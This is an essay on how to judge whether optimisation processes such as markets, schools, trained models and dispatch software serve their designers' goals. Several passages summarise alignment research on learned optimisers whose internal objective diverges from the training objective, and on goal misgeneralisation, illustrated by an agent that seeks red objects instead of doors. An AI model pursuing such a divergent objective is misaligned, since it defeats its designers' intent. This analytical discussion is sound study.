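# How to Judge Whether an Optimisation Process Is Adequate to Its Designers' Goals

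## What is an optimisation process, and whose goal is it judged by?

In mathematics, to optimise is to find the input that gives some quantity its highest or lowest value, such as the delivery route that burns the least fuel. Writers on artificial intelligence, economics and biology use the word more widely, for any process that reliably brings about outcomes within a narrow range that would be unlikely without it. Natural selection is an example because it keeps producing living organisms, which make up a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. Other examples are a competitive market, a school system that pays by results, and the procedure that trains a chess program.

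People set up or use optimisation processes because they want something from them, but a process can be effective at producing an outcome that nobody wanted. A process is adequate to a goal if it meets a stated standard of success on that goal, with given resources and under given conditions. Judging this requires being clear about what optimisation is and who holds the goal.

### Small targets in a large space

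In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed an account based only on outcomes. He starts from a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10^29 atoms would drive anywhere, so its engineers hit a very small target. The Corolla is optimised but not optimal, because a few arrangements would be faster or safer.

To put a number on this, one needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a way of counting them. Take the outcome that the process reached, count every outcome that ranks at least as high (including that one), and compare the count with the total:

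bits of optimisation = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one reached, the process did 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so 1 in a million is about 19.9 bits.

The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such formulas, makes this choice explicit as a default distribution, which describes what we would expect to happen if nobody acted, or if somebody took a standard action. A Corolla scores an enormous number of bits against random heaps of atoms, but might score one or two against the other cars on sale that year.

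The formula doesn't include effort. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, if one ignores time and the number of attempts, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's essay suggests dividing the bits by the resources spent, which gives something closer to intelligence. A high score also doesn't prove that an optimiser was at work. Another commenter gave a counterexample under Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

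The most important limit for judging adequacy is that bits of optimisation are always relative to a ranking. Suppose a head teacher picks the cheapest of 1,024 workable timetables. Ranked by cost, her choice represents 10 bits of optimisation. If the same timetable comes 512th when ranked by how much the pupils would learn, it represents only 1 bit, and a random draw would do at least as well half the time. The 10 bits measure how strongly she selected for low cost, not whether cost was the right thing to select for.

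### Systems that return to course

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) also defines optimisation by where a system ends up, but requires the system to keep heading there when disturbed. An optimising system, under this definition, moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set (the "basin of attraction").

His simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x, such as 1.0, and measures the error as (x² − 2)². It then repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This method, gradient descent, also trains modern neural networks, where it adjusts a vast number of variables at once. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the following steps bring it back to 1.41421. A team of builders has the same property, since they will rebuild a wall in the morning if someone takes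 it down at night. Moving billiard balls lack it, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

Flint and Yudkowsky disagree about a ball rolling into a valley. Flint counts the ball and valley together as a weak optimising system. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes it a stronger one, because the system can then withstand more kinds of interference. *Optimization* (2026), an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, was last edited by Yudkowsky in May 2026. It treats optimisation as a way of viewing a process whose end is easier to predict than its steps. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, but hardly anyone can predict its next move. A ball on a rugged mountain doesn't fit this description, because we predict its path better by following the local slope until it gets stuck in a pit than by assuming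 that it is heading for the bottom. Flint can reply that each pit is then one of the targets, but his definition still concerns the physical system, while Yudkowsky's depends partly on what an observer can predict.

### Optimised, or optimising?

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Filan argued against defining optimisation by outcomes. Such a definition could count a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any account of its aims. So he added a second example, his own liver. Without it he would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine a liver that would make him much richer, yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the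 economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, drew a different lesson from the bottle cap and defined optimisers by how they work internally. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A program that compares plans and picks the best is therefore an optimiser. The bottle cap is not, because its designer searched through possible shapes until one held water, and the cap itself runs no search. An ordinary image classifier is usually not an optimiser either, because the training procedure searched for its settings and the finished classifier just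 computes an answer.

The two approaches classify some ordinary things differently. A tree cut down at the trunk sprouts again and grows back towards full size, so Flint counts the tree and its plot of ground as an optimising system. Hubinger and colleagues do not count the tree as an optimiser, because in their view plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Conversely, a planner with a badly wrong model of the world may search diligently and achieve nothing. It is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' structural test but not by Flint's test of results.

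Neither approach is finished. Hubinger and colleagues grant that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. When Filan later reviewed his own post, he knew of no definition that would let a person recognise optimisation from a system's mechanism. Only the outcome definition is usable for markets and institutions, since a market has no central part that represents an objective. Whether a system has an internal objective becomes important with trained models, because their behaviour in untested conditions depends on what training put inside them.

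### From the goal to the outcome

Designers can rarely select directly for what they want, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that the process rewards or maximises in place of the goal. Things can go wrong when they choose the proxy, when the process selects whatever scores well on it, and when what it selected produces the outcome.

A government might open parcel delivery to competition because it wants parcels to arrive quickly and cheaply everywhere. The proxy is profit. Competition selects the firms and practices that bring in more than they cost, and the outcome is the service people get. A firm can raise its profit by sorting parcels faster or by dropping remote villages, and profit alone doesn't show which it did. The market can also select only from what its participants propose. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the independent writer Gwern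 Branwen, calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine" because it compares bids and offers that others have to think of.

Another example is a ministry that wants children to grow into adults who read and calculate well, and pays schools by test scores. The payments favour any method that raises scores, which includes better teaching but might also include drilling old exam questions or keeping weak pupils at home on test day. The formula doesn't measure what pupils can do ten years later, which is the outcome the ministry wants. If, as some people hold, things don't work unless something forces them to, that outcome may not follow, because the formula puts pressure only on scores.

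The chain has the same shape for a trained model. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step so that the network does better on some score. In reinforcement learning, a method for training systems that act, the score comes from a reward, which is a number that the designers' program assigns to what the system does or brings about. Training raises the expected return, which is the total reward the system collects on average. The result is a policy, which gives the probability that the model will choose each available action in each situation.

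Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maze. The designers want an agent that finds the door, so they give a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red. A policy that heads for doors therefore earns the same reward as one that heads for red things, and the reward favours neither. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the door-seeking policy still works, but the red-seeking policy navigates skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The reward has no influence after training, because the finished model acts on its parameters alone.

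Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is the gap between that training objective and the objective the trained model itself uses to search, if it searches at all. They illustrate the inner problem with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who sometimes decide to have none. They do not expect this analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

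### Whose goal counts?

Most real cases are more complicated than the parcel example, which assumed one government with one wish. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that writing down an objective is a value judgement, because it means deciding which goals to include and how much weight to give each. Choosing which options to list is also a judgement. A model that treats a regulatory fine as a single sum of money leaves out the deliberation behind real fines and the question of who should set them. When an advertiser targets its advertisements to maximise engagement, the best choice for the advertiser may not be the best for society, and an optimisation that ignores the other parties' goals can serve narrow interests.

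Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Partnership on AI, doubted that everybody's goals could simply be combined into a single objective. In a paper subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", he drew on impossibility theorems from ethics that appear to show that any formal definition of what is good for a population violates some strong human intuition. A careful evaluator can still judge a system against each goal separately, and might report that a school is adequate to a ministry's goal of low cost and inadequate to the parents' goal of good teaching. But the evaluator can't say that the school "works" without naming whose goal it works for.

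Some optimisation processes have no designer, such as natural selection and the many markets that grew out of custom. The evaluator then has to supply a goal, usually that of the people who use the process or live with its results. For example, a doctor can ask whether an immune system is adequate to keep a patient alive without supposing that anyone designed it for that.

The cybernetician Stafford Beer disagreed. In a 2001 talk quoted in the newsletter essay *POSIWID*, he said that the purpose of a system is what it does, and elsewhere he saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Taken literally, his dictum means that no system can fail at its purpose. A fire brigade that reaches a third of fires too late would have lateness as part of its purpose, and so would be adequate to it. The blogger Scott Alexander collected replies from the dictum's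 defenders in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). Their most popular reading was the milder claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it alone, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that one should consider this, but objects that the original phrase presents it as the only possible explanation. The fire brigade may instead be late because putting out fires is hard.

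### Is it circular to read an objective off behaviour?

Beer's dictum is a blunt case of a more general worry. If we infer a process's aim only from what it does, we will always find that it achieves its aim. Hubinger and colleagues show how easy it is to construct such an aim by defining an objective that is worth 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a brick maximises an objective defined this way.

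Yudkowsky's answer is that attributing an objective to a system is justified only if it helps predict what the system does. Stating the objective takes words, so it must shorten the description of what happens next. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already shorter than any account of what the coin prefers. We can apply the test by inferring the objective from some of the behaviour and checking whether it predicts the rest.

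MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a formula. Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They construct a family of imaginary mice, one for every possible success rate, each behaving as randomly as its success rate allows, and find the one that best predicts the real mouse. Each prediction is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The best imaginary mouse scores −0.50 on average, while pure guessing scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to cheese. A mouse that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its movements are just as predictable from where the cheese is. Yudkowsky's count of bits does depend on direction.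 A process that lands on the worst outcome in the ranking scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as that one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine what it wants and how well it plans. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a superb one who wants to lose. According to their proof, preferring simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity, so methods that infer goals from behaviour also need some assumption about values from outside the observations.

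*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) challenges the mouse example itself. The mouse could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the cheese is removed, every path is equally good, so a cheese-seeking mouse might move just as a wandering one does. The formula then gives 0, but 0 is also the highest score that any behaviour could get. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This may not refute anyone, because MacDermott and colleagues build on Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his "intentional stance" as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed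 agent.

Judging adequacy is circular only if we infer the goal from the same behaviour we are judging, and usually we needn't. The ministry wanted literate adults before it paid any school by results, and we can learn what it wanted from laws, budgets and complaints. An objective inferred from a system's behaviour is useful instead for predicting what the system will do when conditions change. That prediction can be wrong, as it would be for anyone who watched the maze agent reach a hundred red doors and concluded that it was looking for doors.

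## What standard must a process meet to count as adequate?

Once we know whose goal a process should serve, we still have to decide how well it must serve that goal. A town that wants its ambulances to arrive in time can compare them with the best service anyone could run, with last year's service, or with a figure in a contract, and the ambulances may meet one of these standards but not another. Arguments about markets have the further problem that people use "efficient" to mean several different things. In 2017 Yudkowsky distinguished three properties: whether prices are right, whether anyone can profit from the errors, and whether the system gets the results that are achievable.

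### Prices that nobody can predict

A market price is the price at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell. It is efficient if no one can predict its average future movement from the available information. A price can be efficient even when a rise is more likely than a fall. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The possible rise adds 0.3 × $10 = $3 to the average movement and the possible fall subtracts 0.2 × $15 = $3, so the average movement is zero. A trader gains nothing on average by buying the share or betting against it.

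Yudkowsky compares an efficient price to a superintelligent AI's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will be off by some amount, but it would be odd to expect it to be 10% too low on the grounds that hydrogen is so light, since the estimate already accounts for that. Similarly, an efficient price often turns out to be wrong, and it jumps when news arrives. He recalls a journalist who mocked a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, because its prices moved with every new poll. An efficient price should move in response to news, and it would be a sign of inefficiency if everyone could see the move coming.

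Efficiency is therefore relative to what somebody knows. The same share price can be efficient relative to an amateur investor but inefficient relative to a director who has seen next week's results. The standard theory of asset prices also corrects for risk. Investors want extra return for holding risky shares, so a share's price can rise predictably and still be efficient, provided the rise only compensates investors for the risk.

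None of this implies that the price is good for anyone. A going wage of $9 an hour is a fact about supply and demand, and it doesn't settle what the work deserves or whether people can live on it.

### Wrong prices that yield no profit

Traders correct a price that is too high by selling short. They borrow the asset, sell it, and buy it back later for less, and their selling pushes the price down. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville where they can't do this. It has 100,000 houses, of which 10,000 come up for sale. There are 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only go up, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect prices to fall because they think the local shale-oil business may collapse. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. The managers can decline to buy, but nobody can borrow a particular house, sell it to an optimist and return an identical one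 later. So the price stays too high, and the only people who can profit from knowing this are those who already own a house in Boomville and can sell it.

But any investor who notices an underpriced house can buy it, so we should expect Boomville to have many overpriced houses and few bargains. I find this the most useful part of the argument because it lets us predict whether mispriced houses will tend to be too expensive or too cheap.

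Startup shares can't be sold short either. Color Labs, a photo-sharing company, raised $41 million, including $20 million from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Commenters on the forum Hacker News immediately predicted it would fail, and the team later sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The commenters were right but had no way to profit from it. Yudkowsky also cites a finding by Drechsler and Drechsler about ordinary shares. A broad fund that held only easy-to-short shares would have returned 5% more in recent years than index funds that also hold hard-to-short ones. This is consistent with the idea that hard-to-short shares tend to be overpriced.

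Fees can also keep a wrong price from being corrected. At one point in the 2016 US presidential campaign, a contract paying $1 if Hillary Clinton won cost 60 cents on PredictIt, the only such market legally open to US citizens. On BetFair, a larger international exchange, the odds implied an 80% chance that she would win. Someone with access to both could have bought Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump for 20 cents on BetFair, then collected $1 whichever of them won, a return of 25% before fees.

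Yudkowsky could use only PredictIt, which took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and limited each bet to $850. A winning 60-cent contract pays $1, and the fee on the 40-cent profit is 4 cents. Withdrawing the remaining 96 cents costs another 4.8 cents, leaving 91.2 cents. If Clinton's true chance was 80%, the largest permitted bet would have gained about $184 on average before tax. Yudkowsky estimated that federal and state income tax would reduce his expected gain to not much more than $30, which was hardly worth the trouble. He thinks it would be a mistake to blame the fees for keeping him from free money, because without them other traders would already have brought the two prices together.

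Later evidence makes that last claim look a little too confident. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges, including PredictIt, during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Traders had put more than $2 billion through these markets, yet they report that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges and that some daily price changes tended to reverse, which is a predictable movement. Chances for arbitrage (locking in a sure profit by buying in one place and selling in another) peaked in the final two weeks, when the most people were presumably watching.

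So the prices were not efficient, but they may not have been exploitable, because a trader can profit from a gap between two exchanges only if it exceeds the cost of trading on both. With a 5% withdrawal fee, for instance, a trader who pays 45 cents for one side of a bet and 50 cents for the other gets back exactly the 95 cents she spent.

Boomville and PredictIt are both what Yudkowsky calls inexploitable. A system is inexploitable for you if no strategy you are competent to think of and carry out would knowably get you much more of some resource than other people get. This usually happens when many capable people are trying hard to get that resource and have strategies at least as good as yours. An efficient market is inexploitable because it has no predictable price changes to profit from. Boomville does have predictable price changes, but it is still inexploitable because nobody can profit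 from them.

### Adequacy has two units and a rate

Inexploitability concerns a single resource, such as dollars. Adequacy in Yudkowsky's sense concerns how well a group of people turn one thing into another, so it needs two units, such as lives saved per dollar. It also needs a desired rate and a set of strategies that the group could pursue. The group is inadequate at that rate if two conditions hold:

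actual rate < desired rate, and some strategy in the set would reach the desired rate

Suppose the hospitals in a region save 10 lives for every $1 million they spend, and the best combination of known treatments would save 15. The region is inadequate at 12 lives per million, because it could save that many with known treatments and doesn't. It isn't inadequate at 20, because no combination of known treatments would save that many. This differs from an ordinary pass mark. If a law required 20 lives per million, the hospitals would break the law without being inadequate at that level in Yudkowsky's sense, and they would need new treatments, rather than better use of the old ones, to comply.

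He also gives a looser version, in which a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity that good. The two versions can give different results. A region might reach its desired average of 12 lives per million while ignoring an obvious opportunity, such as a vaccine that would save 1,000 lives for $1 million. An evaluator who calls a process "adequate" should make clear which version she means.

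A system full of hard-working people can produce poor results that no newcomer is able to fix, because what people compete for can differ from what the system is meant to produce. Everyone in it competes for money, attention or prestige, so there is none to spare, however little of these turns into anything useful. In Yudkowsky's model, academics want citations and funders want prestige. Someone who founds an unusually cost-effective charity can expect to do more good per dollar than other charities, but she shouldn't expect to raise more dollars, because they are all competing for donations and the others may be better at it.

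A system can be adequate even when its prices are wrong. Boomville's houses are overpriced, but the town might still be good at housing families on the land it has. Accurate prices don't guarantee adequacy either, since a stock exchange could price every share perfectly while the companies made little that anyone needed.

### One score, several verdicts

The town has bought software to dispatch its ambulances. It scores the results on a scale where 100 is the best anyone could do with the town's vehicles and budget, and 0 means that help never arrives in time. The software scores 70. The old telephone desk scored 60, and the contract requires 80.

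Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable result. The software's regret is 30 points and the desk's was 40, so the town should choose the software if it wants the lower regret. To judge either one as a pass or fail, someone has to set a tolerance, which is the largest shortfall the town will accept. The software would pass with a tolerance of 35 points but fail with one of 25.

The baseline is what would have happened without the software, which may differ from last year's score. The software is a 10-point improvement on last year, but if the telephone desk had been about to hire more staff and would have scored 72 this year, the software has made the service 2 points worse.

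The system fails the contract's standard by 10 points. By Yudkowsky's definition it is also inadequate at 80, because a score of 80 was attainable with the same resources, but it isn't inadequate at 65. The poor score might last, because a rival firm with better software may be unable to win the contract if the town renews with its existing supplier out of habit. A large improvement would then be available, but nobody would make money by providing it.

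These verdicts are compatible because they compare the same score of 70 with different standards. Some standards require more knowledge than others, since anyone can look up the contract but an evaluator often has to guess the best attainable result. The economist Ronald Coase complained in 1964 that his colleagues compared real markets with a hypothetical economy in perfect competition, which made real markets look bad. He wanted them to ask whether anybody could devise a feasible alternative. If nobody can build a dispatch system that scores above 75, a better system could remove at most 5 of the 30 points of regret.

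Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise regret for a different reason in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Theoretical work on AI often measures a system by its distance from the optimum, but that distance can't distinguish a helpful system from a harmful one. A regret of 30 is an improvement if the town used to score 60, but it means the software has badly damaged a good service if the town used to score 90.

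### A floor against catastrophe

An outcome can fall below the baseline without being a catastrophe. If a robot knocks over a vase, things are worse than they would have been without the robot, but hardly anyone would call that catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues therefore wanted a scale of badness, which required a second reference point below the baseline.

They reject the obvious standard, the worst possible outcome, because only a capable system that hated us would bring it about. People usually worry about AI systems that pursue something else and do damage along the way. Their analogy is people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but much less terrible than if the people had set out to torture them.

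They use what they call the orthogonal value instead. Roughly, it is how good the world would be for the designer if its state had nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it is the expected value of a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's true preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The baseline value is the expected value if nobody deploys the AI system. Performance V is then "η-catastrophic", for some number η between 0 and 1, if

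V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 0, anything no better than the baseline counts. At η = 1, the system has to remove all of the difference between the baseline and a world unrelated to the designer's wishes. Values in between show how much of that difference it has removed.

Marklund and colleagues work this out for a toy world of 48 by 48 squares. Reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. Human activity has already brought the state fairly close to the good square, and without the AI the state would keep moving closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the further progress. A path unrelated to the locations of the two squares is worth 0 on average, because it is as likely to pass near the bad one as the good one. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic,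 and the threshold for η = 0.1 is about 7.0.

To show that the drop deserves the name, they use a world in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. The world is a thousand blocks long, wide and high, with 440 types of block. A program that fills it at random needs only 12 symbols beyond some standard wrapping. A program that short is unlikely to describe a park or a palace, so the simplest worlds contain nothing of the city that a player has spent months building. They are also unlikely to contain the city of giant spider-shaped buildings that one imagined designer dreads. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case.

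This part of the argument is informal, as they acknowledge. How simple something is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and one could contrive a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. The definition also requires the baseline to be higher than the orthogonal value, which might not be true where people had been steadily making things worse.

For the town, if the baseline is the telephone desk's 60 and the orthogonal value is 0, the line for η = 0.5 is at 30. The software's 70 is above both that line and the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic for any η.

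### What an average can hide

Marklund and colleagues define performance as an expected value, which is an average over everything that might happen, including the different things the designers might turn out to want. Their floor therefore applies only to this average, and individual outcomes can fall below it.

Suppose the software scores 70.7 in 99 towns out of every 100. In the hundredth it corrupts the address records beyond repair, so the score drops to 0 and the town loses its ambulance service. The average is still 70, so every verdict so far stays the same: a regret of 30, an improvement of 10, a shortfall of 10 against the contract, and no catastrophe.

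Judging by an average can even favour the more dangerous system. If the contract requires only an average of 80, software that reliably scores 79 fails, but software that scores 82 in 99 towns out of 100 and collapses in the other passes, because its average is about 81.

In principle, the average can be corrected by scoring a collapse below 0, because losing the service is so much worse than having a slow one. If a collapse scores −5,000, the average falls to about 20, compared with the old desk's 60. But if it scores −1,000, the average is about 60, level with the old desk. The verdict then depends almost entirely on a number that somebody has to make up and on the estimated chance of a rare event.

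The town could instead set a floor for individual outcomes, such as a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that the score falls below 30. The software fails this test, since its chance is 1 in 100. However, such a floor treats a score of 29 and a total collapse alike. It also does not account for how often the old arrangement failed. If the telephone desk used to break down completely in 2 towns out of 100, rejecting the software for its 1 in 100 would leave more towns without ambulances.

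### Adequate for what, and in whose hands?

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker includes the chance of success in her definition of adequacy. She writes about scientific models, such as computer simulations of the climate. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. Testing whether the whole model is true therefore makes little sense, and Parker proposes testing whether it is adequate for a purpose.

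She distinguishes two ways to understand this. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it then achieves the purpose, even if it would usually fail. It is adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. Specifying a type of use means stating who uses the model, how and in what circumstances. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might want a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above a hazardous level at certain places within 48 hours. The model is adequate for this if they are very likely to get the right answer whenever they follow their usual procedure under usual conditions, such as having electricity.

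On this view, a good model can be inadequate because its users can't get what they need from it. Parker mentions mathematical models whose equations are very accurate but so complicated that nobody can extract an explanation from them. A crude model can also be the better tool. For example, a Dutch team comparing water policies for the Rhine delta wanted a model quick enough to try many policies and open enough to explore with the people affected.

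On her view, whether the ambulance software is adequate depends on the purpose. If a mayor wants to do better than the old desk, the software succeeds in 99 towns out of 100, which most people would call very likely, so it may be adequate. The contract requires a score of 80, which the software never reaches, so it is inadequate for meeting the contract. If a ministry wants to install it in 200 towns without any ambulance service collapsing, and collapses are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one collapse, so the software is inadequate for that purpose too.

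One objection is that this means blaming the tool for faults that lie elsewhere, such as badly trained users. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that use, and that the best remedy may be to train the users. Another objection is that meeting the standard requires more knowledge than anyone can have. It is hard to show, for example, that a climate model will predict the next century's warming to within a given margin. Parker suggests looking for a more modest purpose that is still of interest, such as finding out what might happen. This is sensible advice, but it means that a model that fails for one purpose can nearly always pass for an easier one.

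### Who sets the threshold?

A serious objection to all of these standards is that an evaluator who is free to choose the threshold can reach any verdict she likes. The software's 70 passes if the threshold is 65 and fails if it is 80. The evaluator can also choose the baseline, the purpose, the units and the set of strategies that count as available.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made this point about the set of strategies using the example of murder. Every murder was a chance to save a life without extra resources, since the murderer could have done something else. But we don't conclude that civilisation is inadequate at preventing murder, because making every murderer choose differently might take constant surveillance and many more police. If we compare ourselves with a hypothetical civilisation far more intelligent than ours, everything we do is inadequate. Yudkowsky warns that anyone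 who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue this way against almost any institution. He narrows the idea by concentrating on cases where many people inside the system would prefer the better rate but something blocks them. The threshold then depends on what the participants want rather than what the critic wants, though this offers little to people whom the participants ignore.

Marklund and colleagues make a similar criticism of other formal definitions. One counts performance as catastrophic if it is at or below some number, but allows any number. Another compares a system with a reference policy of the evaluator's choice, so a system can do worse than a very good reference without doing any harm. Their own two reference points remove much of this freedom, but η still has to be chosen. With the town's reference points of 60 and 0, a system that scores 40 counts as catastrophic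 for any η up to one third, and no theorem determines whether one third is a lot. The evaluator can at least report that the system has destroyed a third of what could be lost, and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable.

Even if the evaluator chooses the threshold, whether the process meets it is a question of fact. The main danger is that she chooses it after seeing the results. Engineers who test the components of a simulation sometimes guard against this by stating in advance how accurate each component must be for the simulation's overall purpose, for example that a certain quantity may differ from its measured value by no more than 5%.

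A threshold fixed in advance can still be bad. The supplier would like 65, and a rival might lobby for 90. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, as Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum argued about objectives, and it should be made by people who can be held accountable for it. The town can give reasons for 80 if it knows roughly how many patients die at each score and what a better service would cost. Its case is weaker if it chose 80 only because it is a round number, and weaker still if nobody asked the people who live furthest from the ambulance station.

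The relevant comparison also depends on the decision being made. The town would judge the software against the contract when deciding whether to pay the supplier in full, and against the replacement when deciding whether to switch it off. It could therefore withhold part of the fee because the score is below 80, keep using the software because the only replacement on offer scores 60, and advise its neighbours not to buy it until somebody fixes the fault that destroys the address records.

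## When does a market serve the goal set for it?

Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, a market's outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Many people who say that markets "work" are relying on this result, so it matters how much it covers.

### The first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient if every good that people care about has a market, everyone knows what they are buying, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and there are no externalities (side effects on people outside the deal).

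To prove this, suppose that sharing out the same goods differently would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann couldn't have afforded her new bundle at market prices, or she would have bought it, so it costs more than her old one. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left over for something extra. The new bundles together therefore cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible.

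The argument holds however goods are distributed at the start. If one person owns all the food and everyone else is starving, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because any gift would leave the owner with less. The theorem doesn't cover further goals either. If remote villagers can't pay what parcel delivery costs, a market in which nobody delivers to them can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still not meet a government's goal of delivery everywhere.

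The conditions are also demanding. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect and some markets are missing, as is always the case, the outcome is generally not Pareto efficient. They found that some tax or subsidy could make everyone better off, even if the government has no more information than private firms do.

A car insurer can't observe how much each customer drinks, so it charges everyone for the average number of accidents. A driver who has one more drink raises everybody's premium slightly, but she ignores this because her own share of the increase is tiny. If drivers are much alike, a small tax on alcohol, with the revenue returned to them, makes everyone better off. The drinks they give up were barely worth the price to them, so they lose almost nothing, and they all save the cost of the accidents those drinks would have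 caused.

A real government may not find such a tax, or may choose one that pleases its supporters instead. Fixing one fault doesn't always help either. Breaking up a monopoly that pollutes a river may lower prices and raise output, but also put more waste in the water. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved more generally in 1956 that if one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

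### Testing a market means testing a model

One could judge a market by its prices instead of by theory. For a stock exchange, a natural test is whether prices are efficient, meaning that they have no predictable movements beyond fair pay for risk. But the economist Eugene Fama pointed out that efficiency cannot be tested alone, because recognising an abnormal return requires a model of the normal one. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of the model, a difficulty known as the joint-hypothesis problem.

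Suppose a model implies that shares in small companies should return 8% a year, given their risk, and over several decades they return 11%. Investors may have underpriced the shares, or the prices may have been right and the model may have left out a risk, such as small companies tending to fail in recessions, when their owners can least afford it. Economists have argued about such patterns in real markets since the 1990s. Fama and Kenneth French leaned towards a missing risk, while others thought that investors were overpaying for fashionable companies and neglecting dull ones. Another decade of 11% returns wouldn't settle the matter, because both explanations predict it. Returns that matched the model wouldn't show that the prices were right either, because errors in the model and in the prices can cancel out.

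Some tests depend much less on the model of risk. The large gap between PredictIt's and BetFair's prices for a Clinton victory showed that something was wrong, whatever one's theory of risk. Measuring returns over short periods also helps. A return of 8% a year is about 0.03% per trading day, so if a share predictably rises 5% on the day after good news, hardly any plausible model of risk could account for it. Tests depend most on the model when the mispricing is slow and long-lasting, which is the kind most likely to send investment to the wrong companies for years.

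### The price of anarchy

The welfare theorem gives a yes or no answer, and a market that just misses Pareto efficiency fails as surely as one that ruins everybody. Computer scientists who study networks use a measure of how far short a system falls:

price of anarchy = total cost at the worst equilibrium ÷ lowest total cost attainable

An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The ratio is similar to regret, but it expresses the shortfall as a multiple.

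The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers travel from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. The first is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The second is short and narrow, and takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since x can't exceed 1, the second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and spends 1 hour.

If a planner could assign the drivers, the average time would be

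(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

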